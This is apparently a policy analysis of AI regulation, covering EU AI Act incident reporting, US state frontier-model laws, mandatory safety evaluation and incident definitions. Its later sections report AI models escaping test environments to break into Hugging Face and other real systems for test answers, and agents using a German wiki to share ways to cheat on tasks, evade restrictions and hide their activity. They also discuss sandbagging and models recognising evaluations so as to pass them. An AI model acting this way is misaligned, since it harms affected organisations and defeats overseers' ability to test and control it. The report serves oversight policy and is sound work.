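Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but its status is less obvious. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* both give 2 August 2026 as the date it took effect. A reader could easily conclude that the maker of a hiring tool already has to report the tool's failures.

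Under the amended AI Act, however, Article 73 formally applies from 2 August 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text in full. Under Article 113, the whole Act applies from that date unless an exception delays a particular part. The exception for high-risk AI covers only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so no exception delays it.

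Article 73 binds only "providers of high-risk AI systems". Article 6, in Section 1 of Chapter III, determines which systems are high-risk, and it does not yet apply. No system will have that status in law until December 2027, so the reporting duty applies to no one before then. Annex III cannot confer the status by itself, because it only lists the systems "referred to in Article 6(2)".

Article 111 exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. So even if a court decided that a hiring tool on sale today was already high-risk, its provider could still rely on this exemption.

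Legislators also seem to have expected incident reporting to start with the high-risk rules. In the recitals on machinery, they ask for equivalents of several provisions, including Article 73 on incident reporting, by August 2028, so that these start when the high-risk rules do and leave no "legal gap".

Article 73 is therefore best read as formally applying but having no practical effect until 2 December 2027, though no court has ruled on this. Until then, the Act's only operative duty to report AI failures covers general-purpose models with systemic risk.

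The exemption for older systems could matter for much longer than the delay. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without new obligations, provided the design does not change. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 could still be selling it in 2032 with no duty to report its failures. Most software changes often enough to lose the exemption eventually, though providers and authorities will disagree about which changes are significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

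### Thresholds in California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. In California's SB 53, the total includes later fine-tuning and other substantial changes by the developer, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the training into stages. SB 53 also covers developers that have started but not finished training such a model.

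A frontier developer counts as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. California measures revenue over the previous calendar year and includes that of affiliated companies.

The duties that apply to all frontier developers are fairly light. California requires them to publish basic information about each new frontier model when they release it and to report critical safety incidents. It bars them from making false statements about catastrophic risk or punishing employees who raise certain safety concerns. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. New York and Illinois use the same two tiers, with some additional duties for large developers. New York requires them to register with the state, and the Illinois audit requirement applies only to them.

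Only SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is in force so far. The other two laws follow on 1 January 2027.

Under the revenue test, a start-up with billions from investors but no product to sell could train one of the most capable models in the world and still not count as large, because its revenue is close to zero. It would have to report critical safety incidents but would not have to have a safety framework. An established company with the same model would have to do both.

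These laws also address a narrow range of harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law covers a frontier model that gives thousands of people slightly wrong medical advice, but most of the duties it places on the developer have little to do with that advice.

### State laws for particular uses

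California's SB 243 defines coverage by use, so it can reach products that a compute threshold misses. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, regardless of the size of the model or company. Since January 2026, operators have had to maintain and publish a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users they know to be minors to take breaks. Starting in July 2027, they must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services. New York has had a similar but shorter law since November 2025.

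SB 243 excludes bots that companies use only for customer service, and some video game characters and voice assistants. It is less clear whether the law covers a general assistant that some people treat as a friend. The law's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so a general assistant may well be covered even if its maker advertises it for writing emails. This makes the definition broader than the EU's test of intended purpose.

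Colorado's experience shows how hard it is to maintain a broad law on how AI is used. In 2024 it became the first state to pass a general law on high-risk AI decisions in areas such as employment, housing and health care. Developers and deployers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and most deployers would have had to assess the impact of their systems. The legislature postponed the law before it took effect, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which starts on 1 January 2027. The new law mainly requires companies to tell people when an automated system influenced an important decision about them, explain unfavourable outcomes and offer a way to ask for human review. This may help someone who was wrongly rejected, but the law does not require companies to check their systems for faults before rejecting anyone.

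Other rules already apply to hiring. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and required them to tell workers when they use it in employment decisions. New York City requires a bias audit before an employer uses certain automated hiring tools.

### Five systems under these laws

The table applies these boundaries to five systems as the law stood in early December 2026. It leaves out general law, such as product liability and data protection.

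| System | EU AI Act | State frontier laws | Law for the particular use or product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | On the high-risk list, but the duties start in December 2027 | None for the tool; the model's developer has duties if the model exceeds 10^26 operations | Illinois and New York City rules apply; Colorado's start in January 2027 |
| Companion chatbot on a small open model | Not on the high-risk list; must tell users that it is AI | None | California's SB 243 and New York's companion law apply |
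| Hospital triage system | High-risk, from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on whether it is a medical device | None for the system | Medical device law applies if the system qualifies as a device |
| Government system that scores welfare claimants for fraud | On the high-risk list; duties start in December 2027, or by August 2030 for an older system | None | Varies by state |
| Frontier model used only inside its developer | Largely outside the Act | California's SB 53 applies; New York and Illinois follow in January 2027 | None |

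The hiring tool is the simplest case in Europe, because recruitment is on the list. The European Commission also gives several hiring systems as examples, including one that runs background checks on applicants and gives employers a risk score.

The companion chatbot's model is too small to fall under the American frontier laws or the EU AI Act's presumption of systemic risk. The Act exempts many systems released under free and open-source licences, but not from its transparency rules, so users in Europe must still be told that they are talking to a machine. Its ban on harmful manipulation could also apply in an extreme case. But only the companion laws require the operator to prepare for a user in crisis.

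How the AI Act classifies the triage system depends on the system's clinical role. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, a system that ranks emergency patients without any clinical assessment or diagnosis is high-risk under Annex III, and its duties start in December 2027. A system that does assess patients clinically may be a medical device. If device law also requires a third-party assessment, the product route applies and the AI Act's duties start eight months later. Despite the later date, patients are probably better protected in the meantime, because EU device law already requires manufacturers to show that a device is safe and to report serious incidents with it.

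The welfare fraud-scoring system will eventually be subject to strict duties in Europe. Annex III excludes financial fraud detection only from its entry on credit scoring, and public benefits have a separate entry. The Commission's draft guidelines treat a score that predicts fraud from demographic and financial data as high-risk. But if a government already uses the system and doesn't change its design, the high-risk rules may not bind it until August 2030. A fraud score of this kind rarely needs a large model, so the frontier laws in the United States generally don't cover it. A claimant there whose benefits stop because of a bad score has to rely on the ordinary rules for challenging government decisions.

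A frontier model used only inside the company that developed it can fall outside the AI Act but still be covered by SB 53. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, and its model duties bind providers that place models on the market. The Act's recitals suggest that an internal model can still be in scope if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if its use affects people's rights. A model that writes most of a developer's commercial software might meet that test, but one that only runs research experiments probably would not. SB 53 applies even if the model is never released. A large developer's safety framework must address the risks of internal use, including the risk that the model evades human oversight. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but they do not have to publish a transparency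 report until they make the model available to others.

No single boundary covers all five. California's frontier law covers the internal model, which EU law largely leaves out. The welfare system will fall under the EU's list of uses, but no compute threshold could cover it.

### How wide should the boundary be?

Supporters of narrow laws can argue that broad ones burden small firms. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training can afford a team to write a safety framework, while a ten-person firm may have no one to spare. If the small firm must hire lawyers before it can sell a harmless product, the firm may give up, and its customers will buy from a larger competitor. Even the European Commission's *AI Act* overview states that most AI systems pose limited or no risk.

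There is also a case for concentrating on the gravest dangers, because a regulator with thirty specialists can closely examine the models of a handful of frontier developers but would learn little from ten thousand routine filings. A narrow law is also easier to pass. California's governor vetoed the broader SB 1047 and signed SB 53 a year later, and Colorado's first law never took effect.

The main objection to thresholds based on the size of a model or company is that size poorly predicts how much harm either can do to one person. A small firm's hiring tool can reject as many applicants as a large firm's. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model that no compute threshold now in force would cover. Partly with the model's help, it wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

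Thresholds also become outdated. As training becomes more efficient, a capability that worried legislators at 10^26 operations will be achievable with fewer. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will train models above the threshold, including some that are no longer near the frontier. To address this, California requires a state agency to recommend changes to its definitions each year, but the threshold doesn't change until the legislature acts.

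The EU keeps small firms in scope but limits their costs by allowing simpler documentation and lower maximum fines. The Omnibus extended this relief to companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets. For uses such as hiring and welfare, keeping small firms in scope is the better approach, because a rejected applicant has the same interest in a fair tool whoever made it. A compute threshold is more defensible for catastrophic risks, since the most dangerous capabilities have usually appeared first in the models trained with the most compute.

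A legislature can also apply different duties to different sets of companies. Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon takes scarce expertise, and demanding it of every chatbot company would be wasteful. Telling an authority that a user died takes far less effort. SB 53 already separates the duties to some extent by requiring incident reports from every frontier developer but safety frameworks only from large ones. The same reasoning would support extending incident reporting to models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, and so to companies that could never afford a full programme of safety evaluation.

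## Mandatory safety evaluation

An evaluation duty that reads only "developers shall test their models for safety" does not specify who must run the tests, what they must cover, when they must take place, or what a developer must do if a model fails. A company could comply by having its sales staff give a model a mathematics exam a year after release, even if the model failed and the company changed nothing.

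To have any effect, a safety evaluation requirement must specify who runs the test, what it measures, when it takes place, what result counts as a failure, and what the developer must do if the system fails.

A developer knows its model best and can test versions that outsiders rarely see, such as one without safeguards, but it profits from a good result. An outside tester has less reason to be lenient but depends on the developer for access. If the developer sets the pass mark after seeing the results, it can set one that its model meets. The timing of an evaluation matters most when the developer publishes the model's weights, because it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

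Legislators deciding what to evaluate can easily confuse safety with accuracy or security. Schwab and colleagues rely on NIST's definition, under which a system is safe if, under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. A hospital chatbot could answer 99% of questions correctly and resist every hacker, and still be unsafe if the other 1% of its answers included fatal drug doses.

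### Testing a model and checking a claim

In a capability test, evaluators measure what a model can do, such as break into a practice computer network. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, they try to make it misbehave, for example by disguising a request for a nerve agent recipe as chemistry homework. In a human uplift test, they give one group of volunteers the model and another group only ordinary resources such as a search engine, then compare how far each gets with a task that resembles a dangerous one. A model that only repeats textbook information would show little uplift.

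In certification and conformity assessment, an assessor compares the provider's documents, procedures and test results with a standard. Accreditation checks whether the assessor is competent, which is even further from examining the model itself.

These checks can expose a company that invented its results or skipped a step, but they can't replace a test that nobody ran. An assessor might confirm that the hospital chatbot's maker has a written procedure for updating drug doses but never ask the chatbot about a dose.

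### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act is the clearest binding duty to test a model. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Providers must also conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks.

The article makes the provider responsible for evaluating systemic risk but sets no pass mark. The expectation that testing should happen before release appears only in a recital, which explains the law but does not create duties. The phrase "state of the art" allows the duty to keep up with research, but it leaves a lot of room for a provider and the AI Office to disagree about what the duty requires.

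The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025, fills in much of the detail. A provider that signs it agrees to proceed roughly as follows:

1. It identifies the model's systemic risks. These must include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
2. It evaluates the model for each risk, using methods such as benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies. The evaluators must try to draw out the model's full abilities and guard against sandbagging, which means deliberate underperformance by the model.
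3. It compares the results with risk tiers that it has defined in advance, largely in terms of capabilities.
4. If the risk is unacceptable, it does not proceed until it has reduced the risk, for example by adding safeguards or restricting access.
5. It reports its results and reasoning to the AI Office when it releases the model. For its most capable models, it generally updates the report at least every six months.

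Each provider sets the boundaries between its tiers, so two companies could get the same result from the same test and one could release its model while the other held it back. The AI Office sees both companies' reasoning and can object, which is an improvement on OpenAI judging GPT-6.1 Astra against its own standard.

The Code also requires signatories to use independent outside evaluators unless their model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already gone through the process, or they have made reasonable efforts and found nobody qualified. Schwab and colleagues' statement that the EU's rules stop short of requiring third parties is true of Article 55 but understates what the Code requires.

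According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), companies that sign the Code must give the people responsible for systemic risk within the company adequate staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because testing an agent thoroughly can mean running it for many hours on many tasks, using chips that the company could otherwise use for training.

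Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign in 2025. Article 55(2) lets signatories rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other providers must show it by other adequate means. Article 101 sets the fines for noncompliance, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Schwab and colleagues incorrectly cite Article 55(2) as the source of these penalties.

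A provider violates Article 55 if it does not test properly, or if it finds a systemic risk and does not address it, but a bad test result is not in itself a violation.

### How much of the EU's conformity assessment is self-assessment

High-risk systems such as the hiring tool will go through a conformity assessment instead, once the high-risk rules begin. Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to test the system before selling it, against metrics and thresholds that the provider has defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but gives no numbers.

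The provider then has to show that it has met the requirements. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, it does this by internal control, so no outsider has to examine a hiring system, for example, before an employer starts using it to reject applicants. The provider checks its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark.

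Biometrics, such as facial recognition, is the exception among the eight areas, because a provider there can assess itself only if it has fully applied the official technical standards or specifications. Otherwise it needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. AI in regulated products follows the procedure for the product. Software that reads brain scans, for example, will often need a notified body because medical device law already requires one. Schwab and colleagues note that the AI Office itself assesses some systems built on general-purpose models before they are sold.

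Self-assessment is common in EU product law, and it has practical advantages. Few organisations are competent to assess a hiring tool, and waiting for one could delay a harmless product by months. A company that signs a false declaration also risks penalties if an authority later examines the file.

That deterrent works best when failures are easy to see. If a toy breaks, parents complain and inspectors hear about it. An applicant whom a hiring tool unfairly ranks 400th usually doesn't know it happened, so nobody complains and the authority has little reason to examine the file. The Act therefore relies most on self-assessment where outsiders are least likely to notice a bad assessment.

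### Evaluation duties in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues' August 2026 mapping of twenty jurisdictions found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in sixteen of them, and none in Peru, South Africa, Switzerland or Taiwan. Only six of the provisions are in binding law, and two of those do not require anyone to carry out an evaluation. The other four are Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, the AI Office's conformity assessments, a Brazilian rule requiring courts to have the impact assessments of their AI audited, and an article of South Korean law.

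Ninety provisions call for self-assessment, and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party. Some offer a choice between the two. The independent checks often come from older regulatory regimes. For instance, in its guidance, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects financial firms to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year, as a bank might for any other software supplier.

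Safety testing is the most common method that measures a property of the model, but it appears in only 21 provisions, most of which do not state what counts as passing. Human uplift testing appears in two, one in the EU's Code and one in a British document on how the AI Security Institute, a government body, evaluates models. Four provisions call for testing whether people can stop or override a system. Three are in a framework for government agencies in the Australian state of New South Wales, and the fourth is in Indian guidelines.

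Much of the remaining safety testing is voluntary for developers. The UK institute runs some of the most demanding tests of frontier models, but only on models that companies choose to submit. Singapore publishes detailed test methods that no company has to use. Japan requires tests before release and after a major model update, but only from companies that sell generative AI to the government.

A count of binding provisions can understate the pressure on companies. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". Such guidance works only while companies value the ministry's goodwill, and a foreign developer with few interests in Japan may not. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would bind developers, but none has passed. Two Chilean experts expected Chile's bill to go no further in its current form.

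### Does South Korea require developers to test?

The mapping's abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model's developer, but its section on evaluation counts Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 Framework Act as a binding provision that applies to the developer.

The OECD describes South Korea's AI Act as a legal basis for voluntary certification, and the statute's headings support this reading. In the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) listing of the amended Act, Article 30 is headed "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", whereas the next two articles are headed "Obligation". *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, explains that Article 30 directs the minister to offer information, administrative help and money to small firms that want to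 meet the standards. According to Chambers' *A New Era for AI*, companies must at most "endeavor" to obtain verification and certification before they provide high-impact AI, the Korean counterpart of the EU's high-risk systems.

Industry seems to have read the Act the same way. In October 2025, a trade group representing Microsoft, OpenAI and others asked the government not to mandate outside certification in its implementing rules. The group would probably not have asked for this if the Act already required certification.

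Schwab and colleagues may have classified Article 30 by the legal force of the Framework Act, which contains it. The Act is binding, but Article 30 offers companies support without obliging them to accept it.

Article 32 comes closer to an evaluation duty. It requires a company whose AI system exceeds a computing threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and submit the results to the ministry (quoted in translation in Park, 2026, *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*). A serious company would probably run tests to comply, but the article does not name a test, a dangerous capability or a result that would prevent release. Schwab and colleagues count it as a duty to assess risk, which seems right.

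The ministry's implementing rules do not require companies to run a particular test. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes the September 2025 drafts, under which a company would file its results within three months after the ministry confirmed that the system was covered, and every year after that. Red-teaming appeared only in non-binding guidelines.

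Few systems meet the threshold. According to Park, a system must reach 10^26 computing operations, use state-of-the-art technology, and pose risks that could broadly and significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. When Park wrote, no Korean model had reached that amount of computing, and probably only a few American models had.

The Act is even weaker for other systems. In translation, Article 35 requires companies only to "endeavor" to assess how high-impact AI affects fundamental rights, although ITIF describes the assessment as mandatory. The ministry's guideline also largely excludes systems in which a human makes the final decision. A hiring tool that ranks applicants for a recruiter would probably be excluded, although the EU would treat it as high-risk.

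The sanctions are modest too. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, about $21,000, for offences such as ignoring a corrective order. The ministry also announced a one-year grace period from January 2026, during which it investigates only serious cases such as deaths. A frontier developer that ignored Article 32 in early December 2026 would therefore face little risk of a penalty from the ministry.

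### China's security assessment

The mapping excluded China because it hosts frontier developers. Park groups it with countries that regulate particular applications of AI instead of passing one general law. Its most important rules for language models are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023.

Article 17 of the measures requires a security assessment of any generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise the public. Providers must also file details of their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, these requirements cover most public chatbots, and a company needs the regulator's approval before launch. The measures do not apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a model used only to run research inside the company that developed it is exempt.

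Unlike Article 55, the Chinese system has numerical pass marks. China's cybersecurity standards committee published them in 2024 in a technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The second limit prevents a provider from passing with a chatbot that refuses almost everything.

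The provider can run the assessment itself or hire someone else. The document is formally technical guidance, and the national standard that followed on the same subject in November 2025 is also only recommended. But a provider that needs approval has good reason to meet the numerical requirements.

China thus comes closest to covering every element of an evaluation duty. Its rules specify a tester, a property to test, a pass mark, a deadline and a consequence, since a service that fails cannot launch. They show that a government can mandate such a test, but this one is weak in what it measures. Many of the 31 risks concern political content that the government wants to suppress, and the pass marks apply to the model's written answers to questions, so passing mainly shows that a chatbot avoids forbidden subjects. A model could score 100% and still be able to take over a power company's network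 when someone gives it the tools of an agent.

### Publishing a method instead of passing a test

The American state laws take almost the opposite approach. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how they reduce that risk, and how they use outside evaluators. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

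SB 53 doesn't specify a test or a threshold, and it doesn't prohibit developers from releasing a model after an alarming result. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The New York and Illinois laws follow SB 53's approach, and only bills before Congress would require approval before release.

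Publishing a safety framework binds a large developer to some extent, because SB 53 makes it an offence for the developer to break its own framework. A company that promises to test every model for help with biological weapons, and then skips the test, can face a penalty. But this also rewards vague promises. A developer that commits to "appropriate testing" runs much less risk of a penalty than one that commits to a specific uplift study and threshold. Zhu found that most changes to safety frameworks weakened or removed a commitment, which suggests that developers are already moving in that direction.

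### The case that evaluation science is too immature to mandate

California's restraint is defensible because, if experts do not agree on how to measure whether a model is dangerous, a legislature that prescribes a test may only create false confidence. The mapping supports this concern, since governments have called for many tests without agreeing on what counts as passing. A fixed test also goes out of date, and developers may train their models to pass it without making them safer.

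ITIF expects risk plans and assessments in South Korea to become a formality that shows whether a company followed the right steps, not whether its system is safe. It wants the country's AI Safety Institute to test systems after deployment instead, because a model that looks safe in a laboratory may behave differently in a hospital or a bank.

In *How AI Systems Are Becoming Harder to Monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. The model may have considered this without believing it, and suspecting a test may not change how a model behaves. But evaluators can no longer assume that good behaviour in a test would continue outside it.

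A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that one model in ten would sabotage its overseers if it had the chance, that a test catches 90% of such models, and that harmless models always pass. The probability that a model which passes is nevertheless a saboteur is

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%.

Now suppose that most saboteurs recognise the test and behave well, so that it catches only 20% of them. The probability becomes

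(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 8.2%.

The model started with a 10% chance of being a saboteur, so the evaluator learned almost nothing when it passed the second test. A failure would still be as informative as before. Harmless models always pass in this example, so any model that fails is a saboteur, whether or not it suspected a test.

The best reply to the objection is that immature tests can still be good evidence that a model is dangerous, even though they are poor evidence that it is safe. OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra even though the science of evaluation was imperfect. A duty to test, report the results and act on bad ones captures this benefit without treating a pass as proof of safety.

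Testing after deployment, as ITIF proposes, would be a useful addition, but it comes too late for irreversible harms. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), the World Internet Conference report, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the consequences could be widespread and hard to undo, with thresholds set in advance. It found that most of the 24 countries it assessed were weaker on technical evaluation than on institutions. A legal duty to test could help the science of evaluation mature by producing results that researchers can compare across companies, which voluntary testing has largely failed to do.

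The objection succeeds against a fixed pass mark for traits such as honesty, which a model can fake when it recognises a test. It is weaker against capability thresholds. A model can hide a skill by sandbagging but cannot fake one it lacks, so breaking into a well-defended practice network demonstrates a real ability. The EU's approach fits current knowledge fairly well, because "state of the art" sets no permanent test and the Code already calls for evaluators to guard against sandbagging. The AI Office could also ask providers to report, alongside each test result, how often the model identified it as a possible test.

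Mandatory testing also carries a risk that the tests themselves will cause harm. According to Schwab and colleagues, the UK institute and two frontier developers disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute alone recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. A law that requires more companies, some of them less experienced, to run such tests should also require them to isolate the model from the internet and from anyone who has not agreed to take part.

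## What counts as a reportable incident

A developer whose AI agent breaks into a real company's systems during a test may have no legal duty to tell anyone. Most of the events that reporting laws list must be reported only if they have already harmed someone or something. Several of the AI safety incidents of 2026 caused little measurable harm, but people worried about what the next model might do.

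### Hazard, near miss, incident and serious incident

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, published definitions in 2024 that the EU tries to follow. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system could plausibly lead to harm. An AI incident is one in which it does lead to harm, directly or indirectly. The harm can be an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of people's rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A serious incident involves graver forms of the same harms, such as a death. A near miss counts as a hazard because it caused no harm.

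Suppose a hospital's chatbot draws on an out-of-date list of drug doses. The list is a hazard from the day someone installs it. If the chatbot recommends ten times the right dose and a nurse notices in time, the hospital has had a near miss. If the patient takes the drug, falls ill and spends the night under observation, that is an incident, and if she dies, it is a serious incident. The fault is the same in each case, but the outcome depends on whether the nurse notices and how well the patient tolerates the overdose, so a regulator who hears only of serious incidents will learn about the fault late.

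### The harms listed in EU law

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies complained that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, according to DLA Piper (2025). *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* raises the related question of how regulators can judge seriousness uniformly, since that judgment determines whether the reporting process starts.

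Under the European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025, the word "indirectly" covers harm caused by a human decision that relied on a system's output. If software misreads a scan and a doctor relies on it and chooses the wrong treatment, the provider must report the resulting harm. Most high-risk systems advise people instead of acting alone, so a provider could otherwise blame nearly every failure on whoever followed the advice. The provider also cannot wait for proof that its system caused the harm, because a reasonable likelihood is enough to require a report (Taylor Wessing, 2025).

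The item on fundamental rights is the only one of the four with no threshold of severity. Read literally, it would make a biased hiring tool's unlawful rejection of a single applicant a serious incident. Under the draft guidance, providers should report only infringements that significantly interfere, on a large scale, with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A hiring tool that systematically marks down women would qualify. This is a sensible limit on paperwork, but a provider that hears of one suspicious rejection has to investigate to learn whether it must report, and it may prefer not to investigate.

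In some industries, the AI Act's main addition is the duty to report infringements of fundamental rights. Financial firms already report other failures under their own rules, so A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) advises that they need a separate AI Act report only for these infringements. The Act treats medical devices the same way. A manufacturer reports a missed stroke to the device regulator, but might also have to report to the AI authority if there is evidence that its scan software performs much worse for one ethnic group.

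The draft guidance covers only Article 73, the reporting duty for high-risk systems, which has no practical effect before December 2027. Article 55, which already binds providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, also uses the term "serious incident". But Article 3(49) defines the term for AI systems, so these providers have to work out how it applies to models. The Code of Practice helps by committing its signatories to also report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies its own weights to somewhere outside the company's control.

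### The four categories in the state laws

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, which all three laws define in the same way. An event must fall into one of four categories:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
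3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth category applies before anyone is hurt. The second category covers events that the press would report anyway, because a catastrophic risk means mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

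The table compares how the two definitions apply to invented events. The comparison is based only on the type of event, not on start dates or whether the company falls under the law.

| Event | Serious incident under the EU AI Act | Critical safety incident under the state laws |
|---|---|---|
| A patient dies after a chatbot recommends the wrong dose | Yes | No, unless the developer had lost control of the model |
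| A hiring tool systematically marks down women | Yes, as an infringement of rights | No |
| An agent permanently disables a town's water supply, but nobody is hurt | Yes | Usually only if the damage exceeds $1 billion |
| A thief copies a frontier model's weights and has not yet used them | Doubtful, though the Code of Practice covers it | No |
| A model deceives its developer and disables its own monitoring, with no harm so far | No | Yes, if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

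The EU definition captures ordinary harm much better. The state definition includes a kind of early warning that the EU's lacks, but it attaches so many conditions that it is hard to say when that part applies.

### Hugging Face, Anthropic's review and the German wiki

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills in a supposedly isolated environment, with their usual refusals reduced. The models left that environment and broke into Hugging Face's production database to get the test answers. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI said it had never intended to release.

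Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. Three organisations were affected. In the worst case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had incorrectly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The two organisations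 it had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

Outsiders revealed the third case. On 4 September, Reuters published Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Researchers, including the head of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. From May, the agents had used the site as a message board to exchange ways to cheat on tasks, get round OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. When a moderator began deleting their pages in June, they made backups. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks.

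OpenAI then confirmed the incident, called it an example of misalignment (a system failing to follow human intentions), and said that the industry lacked a standard for disclosing such events (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). More cases followed within two weeks. Independent researchers found at least 12 more websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had acted without authorisation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed three real companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

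### Did California's law require a report?

Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 was in force in July. Nobody was injured at Hugging Face and the damage was far below $1 billion, so a duty to report could arise only under the fourth category. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written for the Institute for Law and AI, a legal think tank, tests the breach against each element of that category. It concludes that OpenAI was arguably not required to report the breach.

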